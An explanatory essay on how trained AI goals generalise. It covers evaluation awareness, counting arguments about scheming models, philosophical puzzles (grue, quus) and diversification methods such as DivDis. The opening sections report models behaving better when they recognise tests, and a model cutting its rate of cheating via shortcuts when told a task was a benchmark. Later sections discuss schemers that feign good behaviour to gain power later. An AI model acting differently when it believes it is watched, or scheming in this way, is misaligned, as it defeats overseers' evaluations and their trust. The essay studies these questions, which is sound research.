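All of this evidence comes from tests, and a model may notice when it is being tested. "Behave well" and "behave well when tested" require the same actions in every situation that the model takes to be a test, so those situations can't show which of the two it learned. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves in those it takes to be tests, and recognises nine tests out of ten. It will misbehave in 1% of tests. Further training against those failures could improve the model's behaviour, or just make it better at recognising tests. A model can behave differently in tests without planning to deceive anyone. For example, it might treat an obviously invented scenario as an exercise and give the answer that seems to be expected.

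Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, discusses an early case, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model scored 0% on misalignment tests because it recognised them. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the ability to evaluate the model "broke", and interpretability researchers later repaired it. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling its honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues report that it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Part of what Sonnet 4.5 learned from training on artificial dilemmas may have been to behave well in that kind of scenario, but it differed from Opus 4.5 in too many ways for the comparison to prove this.

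Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, suggests that the problem is growing. Anthropic reports that the model voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. To detect unspoken suspicion as well, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. It objects that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how the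 awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell how far or in which direction to adjust the audit results.

A small outside experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, describes giving the model a task on which it often cheated by taking a shortcut. Adding one sentence to the start of the prompt, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

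This comes close to a distinguishing example because only the information about testing changed, not the task. A model that had simply learned not to cheat would have behaved the same way with or without the sentence. But the sentence may also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, and peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from one task and a couple of days' work.

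In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. To find out whether a model has learned this, researchers need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence other than its visible behaviour. A model's written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason to monitor internal activity directly.

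### A narrower choice, or an earlier one?

The evidence about pretraining could be reassuring. A network that starts with random weights might extend "do not blackmail" in many strange ways, but a network trained on human writing has learned how honesty, consent and harm usually go together. Training on three million tokens of advice to users changed how Sonnet 4 acted when it had tools and a goal of its own, which would be surprising unless pretraining had already connected giving good advice with acting well. Kutasov and colleagues hoped for a similar effect from their documents, which were meant to teach the model about Claude's character in enough detail that training on some of its traits would bring out the rest.

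Pretraining can also make a model's values extend badly to new situations, because developers choose most of the text to make the model capable, not to shape its values. The same text that made the advice so effective also contained the stories in which an AI turns on its makers. Chance also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models differed more when their pretraining seeds differed, and nobody picks a pretraining seed for its effect on values. In the small models that Chang and colleagues studied, which requests a model refused depended more on the pretraining run than on the data recipe.

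These two views are compatible. A strong prior makes some extensions much more likely than others, whether or not they are the ones the developers want. It should help most on questions that people have written about extensively and mostly agree on, such as whether blackmail is wrong. It should help less on questions that people have rarely faced, such as how to behave when one's makers may be running a test, and much of the writing about AIs in that position is fiction.

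The experiments with stories suggest that developers can shape this prior deliberately, with much less text than pretraining uses. But Kutasov and colleagues added the stories after ordinary pretraining and just before training on the chats, which may have given the stories more influence than if they had been scattered through the pretraining text.

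## Does selection by inductive bias make a goal arbitrary?

Pretraining can make one extension of a goal far more likely than another without making it the one that developers want. This suggests an argument that an agent's goal is arbitrary wherever the training data leave it open:

1. Policies with different extensions fit the training data equally well.
2. The data therefore cannot choose between them.
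3. Inductive bias chooses.
4. Inductive bias does not respond to what the designers meant.
5. So the goal after a distribution shift is arbitrary.

Premise 1 holds exactly for the drone that only saw cows on grass. Strictly speaking, it fails once a few training situations separate the goals, as on the 2% of CoinRun levels where the coin was somewhere else. Premise 2 follows from premise 1, and premise 3 is nearly true by definition, although the random seed also plays a part. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 4 and the word "arbitrary", which can mean at least three things.

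### Chance, missing reasons and missing facts

Suppose the drone reaches the coast, ignores the cows on the beach and flies to the green hillside. Someone who calls its goal arbitrary could mean any of the following.

| Meaning | What it says about the drone | Where it enters the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | With another seed, the drone might have flown to the cows | Premise 3, if the bias is weak enough for the seed to matter |
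| No reasons | Every seed sends the drone to the grass, but only because green areas are easy to detect | Premise 4 |
| No fact | Nothing settles whether flying to the grass continues the goal it had in training | Premise 1, extended from the training data to every fact about the drone |

The evidence is mixed on how much the goal depends on chance. Retraining with a new seed changed which object some maze agents preferred and how much language models relied on gender stereotypes. But all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models failed on passive sentences, and Mingard and colleagues' formula implies that training will almost always select a rule that is 20 bits shorter than its rival. The premises could all be true even if the bias gave the same result in every run, so they do not imply that the goal varies by chance.

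A goal can also follow a strict pattern that nobody had a reason to want. Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' preferences from how the agents were trained, yet no designer had decided that crosses should influence an agent more than diamonds. Such a goal may still match what the designers wanted, but only by luck. Premise 4 supports this meaning of "arbitrary" most directly, and it is the meaning that matters most in practice.

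A trained network's weights already determine how it will act in any situation, apart from any deliberate randomness in its choices. The claim that no fact settles the matter is about whether that behaviour counts as keeping the old goal or replacing it. The best-known arguments for claims of this kind come from philosophy.

### Green and grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman described two generalisations that fit the same evidence but disagree about later cases. Suppose people have examined 1,000 emeralds before some time t, and all were green. It seems reasonable to infer that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defined an object as "grue" if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. All 1,000 emeralds are also grue, so "all emeralds are grue" fits the evidence equally well. But it predicts that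 the next emerald, first observed after t, will be blue. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, concludes that instances do not confirm every generalisation they fit.

Goodman argued that "grue" is not artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before t, and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Sterkenburg similarly objects that measures of simplicity depend on the choice of language.

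If t is the end of training, a network that has learned "green" and one that has learned "grue" are both in the near-optimal set. But the example gives no reason to expect chance variation, since everyone who looks at the emeralds infers that the next one will be green. The difficulty is that neither the observations nor the logical form of the two generalisations determines which of them counts as going on in the same way. We can check the emeralds after t, but we can't test a goal in the same way, because inspecting the hillside won't show whether the drone has kept its goal.

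Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it much more often to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. He held that a category is right because people have entrenched it, not the other way round. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, an article published online in 2022, argues that this solution is inadequate too. A natural worry is that a community with a different history could have entrenched "grue" and defended it equally well.

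Entrenchment has a rough parallel in machine learning. Pretraining gives a network a history of using some categories rather than others, and a language model's categories are largely those of human writers. This could explain why such a model and its designers both extend "green" to new cases in the same way, but it is not a reason to prefer "green" that a user of "grue" would have to accept.

### Plus and quus

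The philosopher Saul Kripke took the problem further in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now answers 125 when a friend asks for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both addition and quus. If they meant quus by "plus" in the past, the answer to "68 plus 57" consistent with that meaning is 5. The sceptic asks what fact about the person made "plus" mean addition, while accepting that 68 and 57 add up to 125.

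Kripke rejects several candidates for a fact that settles which rule the person meant. Past answers fit both rules. An instruction such as "put the two piles together and count" raises the same problem, since "count" might have meant something that matches counting only for small piles. The person may have been disposed to say 125 all along, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition does not determine which answer would be correct. Simplicity can guide a choice between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is a fact about which rule the person meant.

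Even when chance plays no visible part in a network's answers, there may be no fact about which function it is computing. Suppose an engineer trained a network on all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, with 1,000 different seeds, and every copy answered 125 to 68 + 57. Chance would play no visible part in that answer, and the engineer could have worked it out from the weights in advance. If one copy had answered 5, its weights would have determined that answer too, but not whether the copy had been adding and made a mistake or had been computing quus correctly from the start.

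*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's similar puzzle about animals. A frog snaps at flies, but small black dots in its habitat are usually flies, so aiming at black dots would feed it just as well. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of the two it aims at. Belrose and Pope reply that goals are human summaries of patterns in behaviour and have no such precise content. On their view, evolution and training need only produce systems that behave the right way "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter".

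This may answer Fodor, but it does not solve the engineer's problem. A frog in a room full of drifting black pellets will go hungry however we describe its aims, and the people using the drone still care whether it flies to the cows or the hillside. The sceptical argument also applies to everyone. Designers might call the answer 5 a mistake because they built the network to add, but the sceptic can ask what they meant by "add". Kripke suggested that a community can still judge whether someone's answers agree with its own, even if no fact about that person alone settles what they meant. Designers judge networks in much the same way.

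### Can a bias respond to intentions?

Gradient descent uses only labels and rewards, not what anyone meant by them, so premise 4 is true of a single training run. But the designers choose the architecture, the optimiser and the pretraining text, and they keep the combinations that generalise as they want. Similarly, a sheepdog puppy doesn't know what shepherds want, but its instincts suit them because shepherds chose which dogs to breed. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", since otherwise it would not be economically useful. Teney and colleagues suggest a more limited version of this idea, that standard networks suit images because researchers developed them on images.

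This kind of selection has the same problem as selection by training data. Two architectures might generalise equally well in every test and still differ in situations that nobody has tested. The designers then have no grounds for preferring either one, so whichever they keep, its behaviour in those situations does not reflect their intentions. Fewer situations are untested than for a single dataset, because researchers have tried the standard designs on many tasks. But the untested situations include some that are especially hard to stage, such as an agent's first real chance to act without oversight.

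### Do networks converge on shared concepts?

Designers could more easily give a network the goal they intended if networks tended to learn the concepts that people use. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. They define a network's representation of an input as the list of numbers the network computes for that input. To compare vision models with language models, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they found the 10 pictures with the most similar representations in the vision model and the 10 captions with the most similar representations in the language model. The alignment score is the average share of those 10 pictures whose own captions are among the 10 captions, so it runs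 from 0 to 1.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models tended to have representations more like those of vision models, and that among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. They suggest this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and simplicity bias leads networks away from needlessly complicated alternatives. They also reproduced an earlier finding that models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them. But the alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

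Several studies from 2026 question how much these scores mean. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairs to see what scores unrelated representations would get. They found that wider networks score higher on some measures even when their representations are unrelated, and that deeper networks score higher because researchers usually report the best match among many layers. After they corrected for these effects, convergence largely disappeared on measures that compare all the data at once, but items still had similar close neighbours across networks.

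*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with 15 million items instead of 1,024. The score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while agreement between models of the same kind remained stable as the collection grew. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the same other car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest 10 items. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

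These conclusions also depend on the method of measurement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the 10 nearest items lie much closer in a larger collection, so at least part of the fall comes from testing similarity at a finer scale. They also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction for the choice of layers can itself remove a trend towards overall convergence, and they regard the question of overall convergence as open. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) finds that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes the models' ranking.

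Agreement among networks alone would not refute premise 4, because they could all agree on something that people do not care about. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) is more relevant because it examines whether the factors that may bring models together also bring them closer to human brains. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks substantially resembled brains and training data played a large role. They also mention a "sociological bias", since researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do. If that bias explains some of the convergence, the convergence is weaker evidence about reality, but it is a direct example of intentions shaping inductive bias.

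Even a network with all the right concepts has to attach its goal to one of them. "Cow" and "grass" are both broad categories that any good vision model will have. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection, that similar internal structure does not by itself determine what a representation is about. Convergence would reduce the differences due to chance, but the drones might then all learn goals about grass instead of cows.

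Some concepts are simpler to use as a goal than others, but it is less clear how much this matters. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, roughly estimates how many extra parameters a less simple goal would need. If a model has 2^50 concepts, it can label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an intended goal of average simplicity takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest goal available. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, so Carlsmith thinks such differences may be very small relative to the model's capacity.

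But by Mingard and colleagues' formula, a difference of 50 bits would make the simpler goal about 10^15 times as likely. The two calculations treat simplicity in different ways, which Carlsmith himself distinguishes. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, freeing 50 parameters is trivial. If training favours simplicity for its own sake, even a 10-bit difference would lead almost every run to the simpler of two goals that earn equal reward. The experiments on seven-input functions do not show which is true of the goals of large models.

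### What simplicity alone cannot recover

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give premise 4 its most rigorous support. They consider an observer who wants to infer what a person wants from what the person does. In their model, a person has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour is then a policy

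π = p(R).

The observer already knows the person's policy π completely, so watching the person for longer will not help. Every reward function R fits this policy, because some planner turns R into π. One might hope to solve this by choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward.

Consider someone who keeps losing at chess. The person may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and be good at losing. In general, define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

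(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the reversed pair explains the behaviour just as well. Describing it takes only a few extra bits for the two minus signs. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

Some very simple explanations of a person's behavior reveal nothing useful about their preferences. One pairs a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the person's policy, π. Another pairs a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. A short program can build either of these from π. Applying the planner to the reward in any correct explanation also produces π, so these two explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest correct one.

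These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the empty ones. They note, for example, that a full account of human bias would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The negative result holds without this conjecture, because a preference and its opposite are about equally complex.

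A bias toward short descriptions therefore does not select for what people want. Yet people constantly judge each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they did not learn from observation. A language model is trained on many explanations of people's motives, but writing is also behaviour, and taking those explanations as sincere is an assumption of the same kind. Developers build in this assumption when they train a model to treat what users say they want as evidence of what they want. Premise 4 is therefore true of simplicity alone, but false of a whole training process to the extent that developers have built such assumptions into it.

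### Counting the goals that fit

Some writers go further than calling the resulting goal arbitrary and argue that it will probably be bad. Carlsmith examines this reasoning for "schemers", models that perform well in training as a way of getting power later. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, a model that does well without scheming must want gold coins, reward, or something closely tied to them. A schemer could want almost anything, such as paperclips or staples, because a very wide range of long-term goals would give it a reason to perform well in training. On this reasoning, we should expect training to produce a schemer because there are "more" schemers that earn high reward.

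Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument would prove that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, and a function that fits the examples could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other pairs. Almost every such function is useless on new sums, yet the network learned to add. Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. In another experiment, researchers who looked for such solutions found networks with near-perfect training accuracy that scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. These networks had weights close to those of a normally trained network, which scored 98.5%.

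Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is

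- 1/3, if one picks the two end points at random;
- 1/2, if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius;
- 1/4, if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

A "random goal", like a "random chord" of a circle, is not well defined until someone specifies how training picks it. Carlsmith had already noted a similar problem. Knowing that a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is little help in predicting where Bob will eat if he prefers Mexican food. Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, which is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

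Carlsmith also warns against ignoring how strongly training selects. People build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Even if there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, 100 steps of gradient descent that each halved the options would offset that ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million steps. But those steps help only if something in training favours one kind of goal. If schemers and other models earn exactly the same reward, more training of the same kind cannot select between them. One possible difference, he suggests, is that a schemer has to work out that it should play along, which takes about 0.1% of its computation in a toy calculation.

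Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that one can keep the counting argument by weighting each goal by its simplicity. The comparison with addition then no longer undermines the argument, because a preference for simple functions predicts that networks will generalise on simple tasks. But the argument now depends on the weighting rather than the number of goals, and the claim that bad goals receive most of the weight needs its own evidence. One commenter cited CoinRun as a reason to doubt that claim. Agents that saw a few levels with the coin in varying positions mostly learned to get the coin, even though a vast number of strange policies would also have fit those levels.

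In the discussion of the 2026 post, a critic argued that friendly goals are rare under almost any measure, unless the measure includes a lot of specific information. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not that hard for a selection process to favour legs. Developers also deliberately put specific information into training, through the pretraining text and examples of what people prefer. A measure that leaves this information out has little bearing on trained models, and counting possible goals cannot establish whether the information is enough to produce friendly ones.

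Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, but their main argument does not support a figure that low. Even if counting possible goals gives no evidence for schemers, that is not evidence against them. Carlsmith replied that the success of ordinary generalisation is evidence against schemers only if training favours some property they lack, and a schemer pursues the same goal on old and new data. Belrose and Pope mention one such property. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Retraining with many seeds tests such claims more directly, because it samples goals with the probabilities that training gives them.

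### Do people extend concepts any differently?

If selection by inductive bias were enough to make a goal arbitrary, human goals would be arbitrary too, because every learner needs such a bias, including people. A child who has heard the word "dog" applied to a few dozen animals will use it for a breed she has never seen, though countless other ways of extending the word also fit what she has heard. Few people would call her concept arbitrary. The first three premises therefore do not support the conclusion without premise 4.

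Premise 4 has more force against networks than against people because the standard for correct generalisation comes from people. When designers say "cow", they mean whatever people with their own habits of generalising would call a cow. Another person will usually apply the word to new cases in the same way, since people share most of these habits and correct each other when they differ. A network's habits may be just as regular, but an agent that has learned to seek "whatever is bright in the green grid" has extended its goal in a way that few people would. The objection to such a goal is that the network's bias differs from ours, not that a bias selected the goal.

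People's habits also diverge, especially in unfamiliar cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. Where designers disagree, or have never considered a case, premise 4 has little to apply to, because they may not have meant anything definite. The drone's designers would say at once that they meant the cows if asked about the beach, but they might never have decided whether it should also fly to bison.

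## Training several hypotheses and choosing between them

The drone's designers could easily settle the beach case, but only if someone knew to ask them. An ordinary training run produces a single network, and nothing about it shows that another goal would have fitted the training flights equally well. Researchers have therefore developed methods for training several models that all fit the training data but respond differently to new situations. These differences show what the data left open, and someone can then decide which model is right. Most of this work is on image classifiers, but some is on the goals of agents.

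### Two heads that disagree

The method that Lee and colleagues propose is called Diversify and Disambiguate, or DivDis. Besides the usual labelled data, it needs some unlabelled examples from the new situation. With cows and camels, the labelled pictures might show only cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled pictures also include cows on sand and camels on grass. The method works as follows:

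1. One shared network turns each picture into a list of features. Two or more small classifiers, the "heads", each predict the label from those features.
2. Training makes every head fit the labelled pictures.
3. At the same time, training reduces the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, so that one head's answer reveals as little as possible about another's.
4. A person labels a few of the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets most of them right.

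To define the mutual information of two heads, let p(a, b) be the share of unlabelled pictures to which one head answers a and the other b, and let p(a) and p(b) be the shares for each head on its own. Then

I = Σ p(a, b) · log₂( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ).

Suppose there are four unlabelled pictures: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. If 1 means "cow" and 0 means "camel", a head that uses the animal answers 1100 and a head that uses the background answers 1010. Each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs once, so p(a, b) is always ¼, which equals ½ × ½. Every logarithm is therefore zero, and the heads share 0 bits. If both heads use the animal, only the pairs 11 and 00 occur, each half the time. Each pair contributes ½ · log₂(½ / ¼), or half a bit, so the heads share 1 bit.

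| Answers of one head | Answers of the other | Pictures on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1010 | 2 of 4 | 0 bits |
| 1100 | 1100 | 0 of 4 | 1 bit |
| 1100 | 0011 | 4 of 4 | 1 bit |

The last row shows why Lee and colleagues seek independence rather than maximum disagreement. Two heads that give opposite answers on every picture disagree as much as possible, but both use the animal, and neither has learned anything about the background.

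A head that answers "cow" to every picture would also have zero mutual information with any other head, so DivDis adds a second penalty. This penalty grows as a head's overall share of "cow" answers moves away from an expected share, usually the share in the labelled data. The full loss is the heads' error on the labelled pictures, plus λ₁ times the mutual information, plus λ₂ times the second penalty. The developers choose λ₁ and λ₂.

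### What the experiments found

The main test used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In the original version, most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from the training data, so that the background predicted the label perfectly, but kept the exceptions in the unlabelled data. They measured accuracy on each of the four combinations of bird and background and reported the lowest. DivDis scored 82.4%, while two ordinary models, trained independently with their predictions combined, scored 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of two ordinary models raised the score only to 36.0%, so the labels helped little without heads that had learned different things.

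On the task that joins handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, DivDis was over 75% accurate on test pictures where the digit no longer predicted the photograph. Other methods did no better than chance (50%). One labelled example was enough to identify the better head.

DivDis also needed few labels on harder data. On fully correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), DivDis with 4 labels from the new situation did better than two methods that used 128 labels to retrain a network. Part of the advantage may come from the unlabelled pictures, which the other two methods did not use. But DivDis should need far fewer labels anyway, since choosing between two finished heads takes much less evidence than retraining a biased network.

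DivDis did worse when the training data already contained exceptions to the spurious correlation. On the ordinary version of CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and gender is the spurious feature, its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%. A rival method that gives more weight to examples the network at first gets wrong reached 81.1%, but it had to be tuned using labels for both hair colour and gender to do so. Tuned on average accuracy alone, it scored 40.6%, while DivDis still scored 55.0%. On two fully correlated versions of CelebA, which used other pairs of attributes, DivDis scored 85.6% and 68.5%.

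Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on medical data in which the shortcut arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Detection matters most for patients who haven't been treated yet, and their X-rays show no drain. An ordinary network rated an untreated patient's X-ray as more likely to show a collapsed lung than an X-ray without one 71.7% of the time, and DivDis raised this to 73.7%. The improvement is small compared with the results on artificial data.

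### Which examples to label

Engineers who can label only a few examples often use active learning, in which they label the examples the model is least sure about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail when the model has learned a shortcut. A classifier that relies on the background will confidently classify a water bird standing on land as a land bird. Such a picture is a distinguishing example, but active learning is unlikely to select it because the classifier is confident. In a simple simulation, the model was most uncertain about points it already classified correctly, so labelling them taught it little.

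Their own solution uses information about where each picture came from, such as the country or the camera. They average the model's uncertainty over all the pictures from each source, then get labels for pictures from the sources with the highest averages. This can reveal a region where birds and backgrounds are combined differently, even if the model is wrongly confident about many of its pictures.

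Training two heads is a more direct way to find such examples. A head that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background disagree about a water bird on land, however confident each is. Choosing between the heads sometimes requires no new labels. Lee and colleagues took a training picture that both heads classified correctly and highlighted the parts that most affected each head's answer. This showed that one head was using the digit and the other the photograph. Anyone who knew what the labels were supposed to mean could have used this to choose between them.

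### How often the right answers differ

The four pictures of cows and camels suited DivDis because animal and background were exactly independent in them. In a set of 20 unlabelled pictures with nine cows on grass, nine camels on sand, one cow on sand and one camel on grass, a perfect animal head and a perfect background head would have 0.53 bits of mutual information. Training can reduce this by making the heads disagree on the ordinary pictures too (cows on grass and camels on sand), so the mutual-information penalty pushes them away from the correct answers.

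Pagliardini and colleagues developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time and described it in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). It trains separate models one after another, and rewards each new model for disagreeing with the earlier ones on unlabelled data. If two models give probabilities p and q to "cow", the penalty for that picture is

−log( p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q ),

which is zero only when they confidently disagree. This works well if every unlabelled picture is an exception. On one cow on sand and one camel on grass, the animal model answers 10 and the background model 01, so the correct pair has no D-BAT penalty, although it has the largest possible DivDis penalty. On the original four pictures the reverse is true. If D-BAT's first model answers 1010, the penalty pushes the next one towards 0101, which is wrong about half the animals.

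Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved that the two methods differ in this way on a simple task with two features, and confirmed it on the digits and photographs. D-BAT did best when the digit was always misleading in the unlabelled data, and DivDis did best when the digit was right half the time. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best case, and changing the weight of the penalty or adding more hypotheses did not make up for this.

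In practice, exceptions may be rare even in new data. Aligned AI, an Oxford start-up, built the image benchmark HappyFaces to test this case. In its labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled pictures also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expressions and another for the words, and its score is their average accuracy on a balanced test. Two copies of a perfect word classifier would score 75%, because the copy used for expressions would be right only half the time. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% when only a tenth of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched.

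*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method of this kind, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), for classifiers with two possible answers. The user sets a minimum rate at which the hypotheses should disagree. With 20 unlabelled pictures and a minimum of 10%, ACE finds the picture for which head A is most likely to answer "cow" and head B "camel", and the picture most likely to get the opposite pair of answers. Training then makes both heads more confident of those answers and does not push them to disagree on the other 18 pictures. The minimum rises gradually from zero so that small initial differences between the heads can grow into different concepts.

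Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct pair of concepts gets the lowest ACE penalty as long as the minimum for each type of disagreement is no higher than its true rate. For DivDis this holds only if the concepts are independent in the unlabelled data, and for D-BAT only if they always disagree. In tests on six fully correlated datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50% it did best at true rates of 50% and above, but poorly at lower ones. The user therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the true rate. One way to get it is to find where raising the minimum sharply increases the error on held-out data, but Daniels and colleagues chose their threshold for a sharp increase partly by looking at the correct answers.

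### Why inductive bias still matters

Inductive bias still influences these methods, even though they search for several solutions instead of accepting the one that training would normally find. There are far too many solutions to search them all. If a network is flexible enough to give any answers on new pictures, its possible solutions can disagree in endless useless ways.

Benoit and colleagues prove that even a large and varied set of hypotheses may not contain a good one. The idea can be checked on four new pictures whose correct labels are 1100. Consider these seven hypotheses:

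1111, 0000, 1010, 0101, 1001, 0110, 0011.

Every pair disagrees on at least two of the four pictures, so the set is very diverse, but none of the seven hypotheses is right on more than two pictures. In general, for n new examples there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses that differ this much without any of them doing better than random guessing.

Real networks do better than this because each head still tends to learn something that is easy for the network to learn. Benoit and colleagues found that the hypotheses from DivDis and D-BAT differed from one another but also matched the network's inductive biases. Diversification therefore tends to find the hypothesis that the network learns next most easily, rather than a representative sample of the near-optimal set. Whether that hypothesis is the right one depends on the network. On fully correlated Waterbirds and on a dataset of pictures of household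 and office objects, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best. No combination was best on both datasets, and performance on ImageNet did not reliably predict which would do well.

The best choice of network can also depend on the unlabelled data. In one experiment with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and varied the network and the unlabelled data. They had identified one shortcut that a fully connected network tends to learn and another that a convolutional network tends to learn. When the unlabelled pictures contradicted the first shortcut, the fully connected network reached 89.2% and the convolutional one 56.7%. When they contradicted the second, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%, respectively. D-BAT's second model helps only if the unlabelled data contradict what its first model learned.

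In the same study, going from two hypotheses to five brought no meaningful improvement on either dataset. Lee and colleagues did see a benefit from extra heads on images made up of four smaller images, each of which was enough to predict the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%, and on clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. On small colour photographs, the hardest of the four, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, and chance is 50%.

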